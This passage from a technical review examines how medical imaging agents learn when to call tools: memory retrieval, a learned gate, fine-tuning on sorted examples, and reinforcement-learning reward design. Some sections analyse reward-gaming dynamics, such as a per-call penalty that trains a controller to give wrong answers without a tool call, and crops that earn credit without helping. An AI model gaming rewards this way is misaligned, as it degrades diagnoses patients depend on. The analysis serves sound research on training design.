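With GPT-5.5, the memory added 65 correct answers out of 2,500, several times the gain from the tools alone. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 30, though only a third of its questions had a match in the memory. If the memory didn't affect the other two-thirds, accuracy on the matched questions rose by about 3.6 points. That model also improved on other chest X-ray tests, from 66.2% to 69.7% on CheXbench and from 79.8% to 87.7% on SLAKE, although the SLAKE gain was only nine of 114 questions.

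ChestAgentBench has almost four questions for each patient case, so a very close match may well be another question about the same patient. Some of the gain on this benchmark may therefore come from that overlap rather than from experience with tools. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by filling the memory only from other datasets. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved, from 64.0% to 64.7%. This 0.7-point gain is smaller than the usual 1.2 points, but it would be the safer one to expect in a new hospital.

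The memory has two other weaknesses. The software matches cases by the text of the question, not by the image, so a clear film and a blurred one can retrieve the same records. The controller also receives no information about which answers were right, so a tool can score well for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. The case for using a memory like this in a clinic would be stronger if the scores drew on confirmed diagnoses, where the hospital has them.

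With ten cases retrieved from memory instead of three, accuracy fell back to 64.3%, close to the score with no memory.

### A gate between the controller and its tools

A separate model can also take over part of the routing. In *System 1 agents* (Klontzas, 2026), software turns the user's request and the tools' input requirements into multiple-choice questions, and a decision model picks the tool by answering them in a single pass. It chose the right tool, or correctly declined, for 97.0% of 1,952 biomedical requests, compared with 95.2% for the best of 18 setups that used a locally run language model. None of its calls contained invented content, while 5.5 to 19.7% of the language models' calls did. This is a good way to match a clear request to a tool, but judging whether the tool's result would improve an answer is a different problem.

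ToolGate addresses that one. Liu and colleagues leave the controller, its prompt and its tools as they are, and put a small program between the controller and the tools. When the controller proposes a call, the program does the following:

1. It gathers the question, the controller's recent reasoning, earlier calls and their results, and the proposed call into at most 1,500 characters of text.
2. A small language model, which Liu and colleagues don't retrain, converts the text into 384 numbers that roughly represent its meaning. This is a text embedding.
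3. The program adds nine structural features. One is the step number divided by ten. Two are yes-or-no flags, for whether this is the first call and whether the agent has already used the same tool. The other six show which of the six tools the controller wants.
4. Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, multiplies each of the 393 numbers by a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
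5. If the score is at least 0.5, the tool runs. Otherwise the controller gets a standard message that the call was skipped, and carries on.

The gate runs in less than a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor and uses neither the image nor the tool's result. It acts before the tool runs, so when it blocks a call, no result enters the controller's context. This matters because warning the controller about a false result only partly offsets that result's effect.

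Liu and colleagues derived the weights from past trajectories, using answers the agent was forced to give before and after each call. They marked a call as worth making only if the answer went from wrong to right and the agent's final answer was also right, and marked all other calls as not worth making.

This label is simple, but it leaves out half of the rule for when to call. It marks harmful and unnecessary calls the same way, so the gate learns the chance of a rescue (*p*) but nothing directly about the chance of a spoiled answer (*q*). The gate also learns to block calls that help only later. Only 5.5% of calls in one training set were worth making, and training gave these extra weight to compensate, so the gate's score isn't a plain probability. A score of 0.5 means that a call has about the average chance of being worth making, which was 5.5% in that set, rather than a 50% chance.

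Liu and colleagues tested the gate with two controllers on five sets of general images. "Cost" is the amount of text the agent processed, compared with the same agent without a gate.

| Controller | Gate | Accuracy | Cost | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | None | 70.8% | 100% | 2.73 |
| | Trained on other datasets | 71.2% | 64% | 1.00 |
| | Trained on the same benchmarks | 72.5% | 67% | 1.02 |
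| Qwen3-VL 235B | None | 75.2% | 100% | 1.34 |
| | Trained on other datasets | 75.3% | 69% | 0.20 |
| | Trained on the same benchmarks | 73.9% | 63% | not reported |

The agent clearly made far fewer calls and stayed about as accurate, but the 1.7-point improvement for the smaller controller is less certain. For four of the five benchmarks, the number of training trajectories equals or nearly equals the number of test questions, so the gate was probably trained on many of the questions used to test it. With the larger controller, training on the same benchmarks lowered accuracy.

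The gate isn't especially good at spotting useful calls. Given a useful call and a useless one, it scores the useful one higher about 67% of the time for the smaller controller and 61% for the larger, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good enough because most calls had no effect. A developer who copies the design should also try blocking the same share of calls at random, to see how much of the benefit comes from choosing which calls to block and how much from simply making fewer calls.

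A simplified gate whose only input was the tool the controller had chosen did surprisingly well, reaching 72.1% with 1.34 calls per question. It could hardly have memorised the test questions from so little information. Much of the waste therefore came from particular tools that this agent overused, whatever the question. A tool's description could in principle include how much the tool helps on average. But results got much worse when the controller was asked to weigh up its own calls, so that average may be more useful in a gate, or in a rule that switches the tool off.

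### Would a gate work on medical images?

ToolGate's tools read text, found objects and judged depth in general images. A medical version would need its own training and tests. The gate reads only what the controller has written, so if the controller has overlooked a hair-thin pneumothorax, its reasoning will look the same as it would for a normal film, and the gate may block the call that would have found it. The gate also can't help when the controller never proposes a call, which is why the patient in the invented case was sent home. Liu and colleagues warn against using ToolGate in place of human oversight or testing in the field concerned.

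Examples of useful calls for training would also be scarce. At the 5.5% rate, if a hospital recorded 1,000 calls, about 55 would be useful, and those would be spread across every disease and tool.

The closest medical evidence concerns a check that comes after the tool has run. In one version of TUNE, Huang and colleagues left GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.7-Flash unchanged and trained a separate "critic". Each model answered once without the tool and once with the outlined region highlighted. If the answers differed, the critic picked one. These are the average scores on three public medical datasets:

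| Controller | No tools | Tool on every question | Tool, then critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.7% | 71.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 80.2% | 75.6% | 80.1% |

The critic recovered most of the accuracy lost by using the tool, but neither model scored higher than it had without the tool. The no-tool scores may come from a slightly different selection of questions, so the smallest differences mean little. On these datasets, a rule against calling the segmenter would have been just as accurate and required much less computation.

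Training the critic seems to have been essential. In tests with a partly trained Qwen model, a critic given only a prompt and one example lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Access to the images may matter too. On 27 polyp questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, a critic given only the answers chose correctly 15 times. When it was also given the original image and the highlighted region, it chose correctly 20 times. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a text-only gate may miss medically important information.

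*MedHarness* (2026) adds a separate layer that checks a medical imaging agent's first answer. The layer runs only the extra checks it needs, within a fixed budget, and then accepts the answer, abstains or passes the case on. Unlike ToolGate, it can start a check that the agent didn't request.

### How to choose

1. List the questions the agent will face. If they are few and predictable, and the same tool belongs in nearly every case, use fixed rules and keep the language model out of routing.
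2. If the questions vary, start with a plain prompt and accurate tool descriptions. Run a few hundred local cases with known answers, several times with tools and several times without.
3. Sort the results by tool and by type of question. Where a tool spoils more than it rescues, after weighting for the harm of each error, switch it off for that type of question.
4. If the main problem is missed calls, add rules that force a call in the dangerous situations, because a gate can only block. If the controller picks the wrong tool or passes poor arguments, try better descriptions or a memory of past calls.
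5. Build a gate only if many unnecessary or harmful calls remain and there are enough recorded cases to train it. Test it on patients who played no part in the training, against both random blocking and a gate that knows only the tool's name, and count the diseases it causes the agent to miss separately from overall accuracy.

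## Training the choice from worked examples

Rules, prompts and gates leave the controller unchanged. A developer with an open model can instead retrain the controller by supervised fine-tuning on thousands of example trajectories. What the controller learns about when to call a tool depends mostly on which examples contain a tool call and how the developer decided which ones should.

### Teaching a model to write a trigger

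Two systems from 2024 used an early form of this technique. MMedAgent, a multimodal language model, learned to call task-specific medical tools and combine their results. Later that year, *VILA-M3* (Nath, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained models of four sizes to write a keyword whenever they needed a specialist tool.

VILA-M3's prompt lists the available tools. If a user asks whether a CT image shows any liver masses, the model replies that this looks like a CT image and writes a trigger:

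```
<VISTA3D(hepatic tumor)>
```

VISTA3D is a segmenter that can outline 127 kinds of structure on CT, and the words in brackets set liver tumours as its target. Software detects the keyword and runs VISTA3D, which can process the full three-dimensional scan even though VILA-M3 takes only two-dimensional images. The result comes back to VILA-M3 as if the user had sent another message, with the outline drawn over the image and a sentence explaining what it marks.

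For chest X-rays, VILA-M3's tool is a set of TorchXRayVision classifiers, and the message returned to the model lists 18 diseases with a yes or no beside each. The software applies a cutoff to the scores first, so the model cannot distinguish a borderline yes from a confident one. MedRAX's controller instead receives the score itself, such as 0.71, and has to judge it.

To make the training examples, Nath and colleagues ran the tools on existing scans and used a language model to write varied requests to go with the results. They repeated the 65,000 segmentation examples, raising these from 7.9% to 34.8% of the data.

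Examples like these teach a model to match a request to a tool, but not to judge whether the tool will improve the answer, because the method never compares answers with and without the call. On one chest X-ray test covering three findings, the classifiers' results raised the average score of each of the four versions of VILA-M3 by 1.3 to 5.0 points. For pneumothorax, however, the scores of the two largest versions fell by 4.4 and 2.0 points. Both had scored 55.9 without the classifiers, which scored 50.4 on their own.

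### Sorting questions by who can answer them

Meissa's training examples, from March 2026, depend on what a model can answer without help. Chen and colleagues started with two models and medical questions with known answers. The "student", Qwen3-VL-4B, would become Meissa and is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. The "teacher", Gemini-3-flash, is a stronger commercial model.

1. The student tries every question without tools. Each one it gets right becomes a direct example, and there are 8,200 of these.
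2. The teacher tries the remaining questions, also without tools. Its correct answers become reasoning examples (9,800).
3. The teacher tries whatever is left with outside help, up to eight times per question. The first attempt that reaches the right answer and passes a set of quality checks becomes a tool example (23,900).
4. Chen and colleagues discard the rest.

Depending on the dataset, "outside help" could mean that the teacher called MedRAX's chest X-ray tools, zoomed in on an image and outlined parts of it, ran a debate between language models in specialist roles, or ordered examinations for a simulated patient. Only 3,500 of the 23,900 tool examples use MedRAX's tools.

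Each successful attempt also goes into the training data twice. The first version is the original record, including the teacher's mistakes and expressions of doubt. For the second, a model receives the correct answer and the tool results, then rewrites the reasoning but keeps the same tool calls. The 23,900 figure appears to include both versions, which would mean about 12,000 different questions.

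For chest X-rays, the teacher had strict instructions to inspect the image first, call a tool only to resolve uncertainty, normally make no more than two calls, and stop if two results in a row didn't change its assessment. The student's prompt has only general advice, such as to avoid redundant tool calls, so the student has to learn the rest from the examples.

### One film, three possible examples

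Suppose the training set includes the invented film with the small pneumothorax, and the recorded answer is "yes".

If the student says "yes", the film becomes a direct example. If it says "no", the teacher looks at the film without tools. If the teacher notices the hair-thin line and says "yes", its explanation becomes a reasoning example, which encourages the student to look harder but not to call a tool. If the teacher misses the line too, it gets MedRAX's tools, receives the score of 0.71 and the box along the upper left chest wall, and answers "yes". The whole record then becomes a tool example.

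Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to produce each saved text when given its question and image. Given a new film, the trained student writes some reasoning and then either an answer or a tool call. The likelihood of each depends on what followed similar questions in training. The student therefore needs no separate router, and unlike ToolGate's text-only gate, it also has the image when it chooses.

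The odds also depend on how many examples of each kind there are. Suppose a third of the pneumothorax questions became tool examples. Because each tool example counts twice, half of the pneumothorax examples would contain a call. This doubling probably makes the controller call the tool more often than the sorting alone would.

Training is also limited by what the student model can detect in an image. If it cannot detect the line that marks a pneumothorax, it cannot learn that a particular film needs a tool. It can learn that questions about pneumothorax often led to a tool call and start calling tools for all of them, but a fixed rule could do the same.

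### Does the sorting teach routing?

Chen and colleagues applied the same three categories to questions that the trained Meissa answered, and counted how often it used outside help.

| Kind of question | Answered directly | Used tools or other help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (the student can answer it) | 96% | 4% |
| Medium (the teacher can answer it without tools) | 62% | 38% |
| Hard (it needs outside help) | 3% | 97% |

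Meissa clearly learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. Its behavior on medium questions is harder to interpret, because it called for help on 38% of them even though their training examples contain no calls. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of a finely graded sense of its own confidence. Departing from the examples could be sensible, since a small model can't always reproduce a large one's reasoning and may do better with a tool. But these percentages don't show how many calls led to a right answer.

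Chen and colleagues retrained the model without some kinds of examples to see what each kind contributes. This table gives the model's accuracy on benchmarks from its training datasets, on benchmarks new to it, and overall.

| Examples used in training | Familiar | New | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 61.2% | 46.6% | 56.6% |
| Direct and tool | 59.8% | 46.9% | 55.8% |
| Reasoning and tool | 63.7% | 51.0% | 59.7% |
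| All three | 66.3% | 50.3% | 61.3% |

Leaving out the direct examples, which most plainly train a model not to call the tool, lowers the overall score by only 1.6 points and slightly improves results on new benchmarks. Leaving out the reasoning examples lowers the score by 5.5 points. Those examples also train the student on a stronger model's reasoning about medical images, so much of their benefit may come from better answers rather than better decisions about when to call the tool.

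A different comparison separates the two more clearly and gives the best evidence that the sorting itself works. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Meissa whose tool examples came from randomly chosen questions instead of the hardest ones. It scored 58.5% on ChestAgentBench with 1.8 actions per question, while Meissa scored 62.8% with 1.7. Since Meissa took no more actions, its advantage presumably came from using tools on better-chosen questions.

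Adding the rewritten trajectories to the original records also helped, mainly on familiar benchmarks, where the model's score rose from 57.6% to 66.3%. On new benchmarks, it rose only from 49.7% to 50.3%. The full gain may therefore not carry over when a developer moves an agent to a new hospital.

### Taking the tools away

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of interfering with the tools. On questions where Meissa had chosen to get help, they reworded the tools' output, replaced the returned images with blank or random ones, or switched the tools off. The first column of results averages three datasets on which Meissa could use zooming and outlining tools. The other two columns are for MedRAX's chest X-ray tools.

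| Change | Zooming and outlining | MIMIC-CXR-VQA | ChestAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 72.0% | 66.5% |
| Reworded output | 73.4% | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| Tools off | 71.4% | 60.1% | 54.2% |
| Blank images | 67.4% | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Random images | 60.3% | 58.6% | 51.4% |

Switching off the zooming and outlining tools lowered Meissa's accuracy by only 2.8 points. It still answered 71.4% of the questions correctly without the tools, even though it had chosen to use them on every question. By the definitions used here, the calls on those correctly answered questions were unnecessary or harmful. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, because many of the questions allow only "yes" or "no", but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Meissa calls tools only when it needs them.

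Switching off the chest X-ray tools lowered Meissa's score by about 12 points, so those calls were much more useful than zooming. One likely reason is that a zoomed image only shows Meissa part of the same picture, while MedRAX's classifier and report generator add the output of separately trained models. The MIMIC-CXR-VQA result is more reliable than the ChestAgentBench one, because the 54.2% for ChestAgentBench is identical to Meissa's score when it answers the entire benchmark directly, which is odd for a set of questions that should be harder than average.

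Chen and colleagues argue that the large drops with blank and random images prove that Meissa uses what its tools return. That seems right, but the drops also mean that Meissa cannot reliably ignore a useless result. With the zooming and outlining tools, random images lowered the score by 13.9 points, five times the drop from having no tools. If a fifth of the returned images were as bad as the random ones, Meissa would on average do no better than with no tools.

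### Labels that go out of date

Meissa may call tools on so many questions it can answer alone partly because the labels reflect what the student could answer before training. Fine-tuning raised the student's score for answering directly on ChestAgentBench from 46.6% to 54.2%. Some questions that once needed a tool no longer did, but their training examples still contained calls. A developer could sort the questions again with the trained model and repeat the training, although Chen and colleagues don't report trying this.

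The labels are also specific to one set of tools. *DeepTumorVQA* gave Meissa new tools for questions about tumours on CT, including one that supplies medical knowledge. A score of 1 on its overlap measure means the agent used exactly the tools in the reference trajectory. When the tools always returned correct results, Meissa scored 0.988 on measurement questions but only 0.479 on recognition questions. On questions that needed medical reasoning, it called the knowledge tool only 11.4% of the time.

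After further fine-tuning on the new tools, Meissa called the knowledge tool on 89.7% of those questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 50.6% to 61.5%. *DeepTumorVQA* attributes the whole gain to the extra calls. They probably don't explain all of it, because the same training also made Meissa much better at following the rest of the reference trajectory. Still, a controller that routes well among chest X-ray tools can't be expected to do the same with CT tools it has never used.

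Repeating the process is cheap. Chen and colleagues spent $450 on about 105,000 calls to the teacher, and training took 12 hours on eight graphics processors. A hospital that cannot send data to a commercial model could use an open one as the teacher. When they tried this with a 32-billion-parameter model, Meissa's overall accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.0%.

### Lucky guesses

The sorting also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose the student gets 1,000 yes/no questions, can answer 400 and guesses on the other 600. About 300 of the guesses will be right, so about 43% of the 700 direct examples will be lucky guesses. The teacher then gets the 300 questions that the student got wrong. If it also has to guess, about 150 of them become reasoning examples. In total, about 450 of the 600 questions that the student guessed on would train Meissa to answer without a tool.

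Examples of tool use can also come from lucky guesses. The teacher gets one attempt without tools but up to eight with them. If it guessed at random each time on a yes/no question, it would have a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but a correct answer on the sixth attempt is still poor evidence that the tools helped. A fairer test would allow the same number of attempts without tools.

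Chen and colleagues use several safeguards, but none would catch a lucky guess with a plausible explanation. Their software flags reasoning that mentions a disease or body part found in neither the question nor the tool results, and it rejects trajectories that repeat the same call. It also keeps only a third of the "yes" answers to yes/no questions, so that the student can't do well by always answering "yes". Another AI model, Claude Opus, reviews a tenth of the remaining trajectories.

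It's hard to tell how many labels are wrong. A question contains no sign that a model once guessed it correctly, so if luck had decided many of the labels, Meissa could hardly have matched them as well as it did on easy and hard questions. But when Chen and colleagues allowed no tool rounds, Meissa got only 61.2% of easy questions right. If "easy" means the same thing in that test, the untrained student had answered all of these questions correctly, yet after training it got almost two in five wrong.

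One remedy is to give the student each question five times and keep a direct example only if all five answers are right. In the invented example, that would cut the student's lucky direct examples from 300 to about 19, if the guesses were independent. It wouldn't help with a student that answers "no" to every question about pneumothorax, because that student would be right about every normal film all five times. Developers also need to check that the student answers "yes" for films that do show a pneumothorax before they treat its "no" as knowledge.

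### The questions that nobody solved

Chen and colleagues discarded about 64,600 questions, far more than they kept. For MedRAX's chest X-ray tools alone, they discarded 14,300 and kept 4,900 examples. Some of the discarded questions were solvable, since the filters also removed badly formed calls, overlong trajectories and surplus "yes" answers. Chen and colleagues do not break down the discards by reason. They also report that 89% of single attempts on the hardest questions succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with so many discards unless most were removed for some reason other than a wrong answer.

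Meissa's training data excluded every question that neither model nor any of the tools could answer correctly. A clinical agent should stop and pass such questions to a person, but the training data contained no examples of this because every trajectory ends with a correct answer.

This may help explain why Meissa kept searching the normal-looking X-rays of the 18-year-old with scarred airways. On another question about the same X-rays, none of its six tool calls found anything wrong. It then described a thickened airway that no tool had reported, and chose the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues blame the length of the accumulated text, which may also have contributed.

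The Meissa paper acknowledges that the model has no mechanism for declining to answer. The model also lacks calibrated uncertainty, which would mean that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The paper says that a person must stay involved in clinical use, and suggests that future versions should answer only when their confidence is high enough.

Some of the discarded questions could help with that. A developer could pick out those for which every attempt gave a wrong answer, ask clinicians to check that the recorded answer is correct, and add the questions as examples that end in deferral. The proportion would matter, because if all 64,600 were added, they would outnumber the other examples by three to two, and the controller might learn to pass most of its work to the clinician.

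## Training the choice by reward

Meissa's fine-tuning examples covered only the questions that its student or teacher could answer. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for each attempt, not an example to copy. Small details of how attempts are scored therefore strongly affect what the controller learns about tools.

### How GRPO compares attempts

The systems below all use group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works like this:

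1. The controller makes a group of attempts at one question, typically eight.
2. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward.
3. Software converts each reward into an "advantage", which is (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. Tool results are left out, because the controller didn't write them.

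Suppose the controller makes four attempts at the invented pneumothorax film. It correctly answers "yes" in two and answers "no" in the other two. It calls the classifier in one right attempt and one wrong one. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The table shows how the advantages change if the developer adds 0.2 for a right answer with a call, or instead subtracts 0.1 for every call.

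| Attempt | Correctness only | Bonus of 0.2 | Cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a call | +1 | +1.17 | +0.90 |
| Right, direct | +1 | +0.81 | +1.09 |
| Wrong, with a call | −1 | −0.99 | −1.09 |
| Wrong, direct | −1 | −0.99 | −0.90 |

A correctness reward gives no preference between calling the tool and answering directly in this group, but it can still teach the model when to call over many attempts. If three of four attempts with a call were right and only one of four direct attempts was, the calls would have an average advantage of +0.5 and the direct answers −0.5. A correctness reward therefore favours calling when the tool corrects more answers than it spoils, which is the rule *p* > *q* for a free call. But it doesn't discourage unnecessary calls, and because every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, a useless call in a successful attempt gets as much credit as a useful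 one.

### A bonus for calling

The bonus in the table favours the tool call even though the direct answer was also right. The effect is stronger on an easier film. If all four attempts are right and two used the tool, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then discourages a right direct answer as strongly as it would normally discourage a wrong one.

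Two systems for medical images nevertheless use a bonus like this. In *MEDVISTAGYM*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a training environment with 15 tools, including segmenters, a classifier and literature search, and used it to train a controller called MedVista-R1. The controller earns the bonus only if it calls a tool and answers correctly. This rule gave higher accuracy than no bonus or a bonus for calling a tool regardless of the answer.

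As Lu and colleagues describe it, MedVistaGym's reward gives credit for a correct answer only when the attempt is well formed, with reasoning, a tool call, more reasoning and then an answer. Taken literally, this means a correct direct answer earns nothing. Such a reward can train a controller to choose a tool and use its result, but not to decide when to answer without one.

The training made the tools useful. Before training, giving the base model, InternVL3-8B, access to the tools lowered its average accuracy on six medical benchmarks from 54.7% to 38.9%. After training, it averaged 63.1% with them. But about three quarters of the 8.4-point gain over the base model without tools came from one benchmark, SLAKE, where accuracy rose from 43.1% to 81.4%. Accuracy changed by 1.5 points or less on three of the others and fell by 2.2 points on VQA-RAD.

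The other system is Ophiuchus, from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Tool-Augmented Thinking with Images for Medical Image Analysis*. Its controller, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can zoom in or call either of two segmenters, SAM2 and BiomedParse. Training has three stages:

- **Imitation.** The model copies 30,000 trajectories by GPT-5. Most of the questions are ones that GPT-5 got wrong alone and right with tools, but about 3,000 in the training data are ones it could answer directly.
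- **Self-correction.** Jiang and colleagues looked for questions that an early version of the model got wrong and a later version got right with different tool calls. They merged each such pair of attempts into one example, and trained on about 3,000 of these.
- **Reward.** The model practises on another 30,000 questions with GRPO, making eight attempts at each and up to six tool calls per attempt.

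In the reward stage, a correct multiple-choice answer earns 1 point, plus 2 more if the agent used a tool to reach it. In the four-attempt example, the rewards would be 3 for the correct answer with a tool call, 1 for the correct direct answer and 0 for each wrong answer. The corresponding advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so training does not reinforce the correct direct answer.

Jiang and colleagues found that Ophiuchus, a controller trained by reward, rarely called tools on questions that the base model could already answer without them. It did so on only 0.6% to 4.8% of these questions across eight benchmarks. During training, the number of calls rose at first and then fell.

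A likely reason is that GRPO can compare only the attempts the controller makes. If imitation has taught the controller to call a tool in only 1% of its attempts at easy questions, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing any call. In the other groups, no attempt receives the bonus, so it has no effect. This would also explain why a version of Ophiuchus trained by reward alone used tools too little throughout, despite the generous bonus.

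The low rates may not mean that Ophiuchus calls tools selectively, though. The base model got only 50.4% of PathVQA questions right, so some of those right answers were probably guesses. Ophiuchus cannot identify another model's lucky guesses, yet it called a tool on only 1.4% of the questions that the base model got right. It may call tools rarely on all PathVQA questions. Comparing this rate with the rate on questions the base model got wrong would show whether it does.

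### A price on calling

A developer who wants fewer calls can subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. In the mixed group, a penalty of 0.1 per call makes a difference of only 0.2 in advantage. If all four attempts are right and two of them made a call, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The attempts with a call then get an advantage of −1 and the direct answers get +1, a difference ten times as large. A penalty of 0.001 would produce the same advantages.

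For an easy film, that lesson is right but far too strong. It becomes harmful when all four attempts are wrong. The two attempts that called a tool then earn −0.1 each and the two direct answers earn 0, so the calls again get −1 and the direct answers +1. These are the hardest questions, and a controller that learned to use its tools better might eventually answer them correctly. Training instead pushes it to avoid the −0.1 penalty by giving wrong answers without calling a tool.

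This follows from the formula. When every attempt has the same outcome, their rewards differ only in the penalty for calls, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies that difference. *When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result for groups in which every attempt is right. If no call in the group earns credit, the advantages depend on how many calls each attempt made and not on the size of the penalty per call.

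To address this, they apply the full GRPO formula only to correctness. For the penalty for calling the tool, they subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the invented group where every attempt is right, the penalty term would then be −0.05 for a call and +0.05 for a direct answer. When every attempt is wrong, they drop the penalty.

On tests with everyday images, their controller scored 6.3 to 9.4 points higher than one trained on correctness alone, while making almost the same number of calls (1.78 per question against 1.84). The two controllers differ in both reward and normalisation, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the inflated penalty does by itself.

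A further hint comes from *AutoTool*, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained on general images in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* They trained it to begin each answer with a marker that turns its zoom tool on or off. A right answer adds 1 point to the reward in either mode. A wrong answer adds nothing with the tool off and subtracts 0.5 if AutoTool used the tool. When every answer in a group is wrong, this deduction has the same effect as the penalty per call.

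Ma and colleagues report that the controller tends to drift towards the tool-off mode, so it gets too little training with the tool. They attribute this to the base model's tendencies and to rewards being easier to earn by answering directly. The inflated penalty on hard questions would also favour the tool-off mode, but they don't separate the effects of these causes.

Training varies the weight on the extra points to keep both modes in use. For example, if only 20% of recent attempts had the tool on, the weight rises by 0.3 for attempts with the tool on and falls by 0.3 for attempts with it off. Near the end of training, both weights return to the same value and the controller chooses freely. Changing the weights helps when some attempts with the tool are right, but it has no effect when every attempt in a group is wrong, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the change.

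AutoTool improved on its base model's accuracy by 21.8% on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs. The explicit marker also records the decision to answer directly, and a hospital's fixed rules could use it to force the tool on. The paper doesn't explore this use for medicine.

### Credit for the call itself

A bonus or a flat penalty treats all calls alike. Peng and colleagues instead test whether each crop their controller takes makes the right answer more likely than answering directly would, and whether it helps more than a random patch of the same size from the same image. If the random patch helps as much, the controller gained from the act of cropping, not from what the crop showed. In the controller they started from, only 10 to 12% of crops passed both tests, and about two thirds of the credit from a correctness reward went to crops that failed both.

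MedPACT applies this idea to medical images. Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment*, trained it from Qwen3-VL models of two sizes, without example trajectories. Suppose the controller crops the upper left edge of the pneumothorax film. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 before the crop, 0.70 with the crop, and an average of 0.45 with random patches instead. The crop's immediate credit is the smaller of its gains over no crop and over random patches, which is 0.25.

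MedPACT also credits crops that don't answer the question but show where to look next. It samples the controller's next moves after the real crop and after random patches, carries out all of them from the history that contains the real crop, and compares how likely the right answer becomes. The crop earns prospective credit if it led to better moves and if continuing is better than answering at once. MedPACT keeps whichever credit is larger, moves it 0.05 towards zero and multiplies it by 0.2.

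The invented crop would receive a credit of 0.04. Cheng and colleagues add this credit after the GRPO division, so a small credit stays small. They apply it only to the words of the tool call, so a useful crop can earn credit in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer without making that answer more likely.

The clearest evidence that this works comes from testing the trained models with and without the crop tool. These are results for the larger model, averaged over two datasets it had trained on and two that were new to it:

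| Reward | Familiar, no tool | Familiar, with tool | New, no tool | New, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.3% | 67.7% | 45.2% | 45.7% |
| Correctness and credit for crops | 67.2% | 75.1% | 45.4% | 49.9% |

Both rewards produced equally good direct answers. The tool added only half a point with the correctness reward, but 7.9 points on familiar datasets and 4.5 on new ones with credit for each crop. The smaller model showed the same pattern. MedPACT achieved these gains with about one crop for every two questions. MedVR, an earlier medical system that Cheng and colleagues retrained on the same data, made more than two crops per question and was less accurate.

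Two training choices probably helped. Cheng and colleagues began half of the attempts at each question with a forced crop, so the controller always had some practice with the tool. They also kept only questions that the base model had answered correctly in one to six of eight tries. This made groups of attempts that were all right or all wrong less common, but it also excluded the hardest questions from training.

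The credit estimates are noisy. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly estimated the credit for the same 100 crops, and 18% of the time the sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from that of a more careful estimate. This may not matter much, because training averages over many crops. The reported spread in accuracy comes from testing one trained model three times, so it leaves out variation between training runs. A second training run might give a somewhat different gap.

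The bigger limitation for agents with specialist tools is that a crop, like Meissa's zoom, adds no information from a separately trained model. Cheng and colleagues also tried tools that draw boxes, measure lines or rotate the image, but found no consistent gain. These tools don't contain a separately trained model either, since the controller supplies their coordinates.

Extending the method to a classifier is not straightforward, because it tests whether the controller used a result by swapping in a neutral substitute. Peng and colleagues restrict their method to crops for this reason. A random patch can replace a crop, but it is less clear what should replace a pneumothorax score of 0.71. A score from another patient's film is one candidate, but it would give the controller false information rather than just no information, so a call could be rewarded just because its result was less misleading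 than the substitute.

### Rewarding the evidence that the answer needs

*NTEP-R* needs no substitute because it specifies in advance what a good call should find. Long, Liu and colleagues developed it for general images and web search in *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026). A stronger model uses the controller's early attempts at each training question to write a short list of necessary steps. Each step has a goal, a tool and the fact that the tool should supply. For the pneumothorax film, a step might be to check the upper left edge with the classifier and get a high score.

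During training, another model judges every call. The scoring is as follows:

- 0.7 when the controller's next reasoning states a necessary fact
- 0.3 when a call first aims at a necessary goal
- −0.3 when a call aims at no outstanding goal
- −0.1 when a call repeats a goal

The software divides the total by the number of steps, halves it and adds it to the reward for the answer.

Unlike Peng and colleagues, Long and colleagues apply the usual GRPO division to all of this, which changes what the model learns when every attempt in a group is wrong. Suppose two of four wrong attempts made a call and found the one necessary fact, and the other two made no call. The attempts with calls earn 0.5 each and have advantages of +1, so training on a hard question now encourages calling. If the two calls had failed to find the fact, their advantages would have been −1. The division magnifies any remaining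 differences in reward between the attempts, so it is dangerous with a flat penalty for calling but useful with a good measure of progress.

The choice of what to reward affects both how often a controller calls a tool and how accurately it answers. When Long and colleagues rewarded only the aim of a call, without rewarding finding the fact or penalising repeats, the controller averaged 5.36 calls per question and its accuracy on search questions was 34.6%. With the full reward, it averaged 1.55 calls and its accuracy was 59.4%. When asked when a video game came out on the Nintendo Switch, the controller trained only on aim found the date with its first search and then ran eight more, while the one trained with the full reward searched once and answered.

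Training with a reward for correctness alone gave almost the same overall accuracy as the full reward (69.6% against 69.7%) but led to twice as many calls. Long and colleagues trained the correctness-only version on fewer questions, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that the full reward helped by reducing unnecessary calls, whereas MedPACT's credit also raised accuracy.

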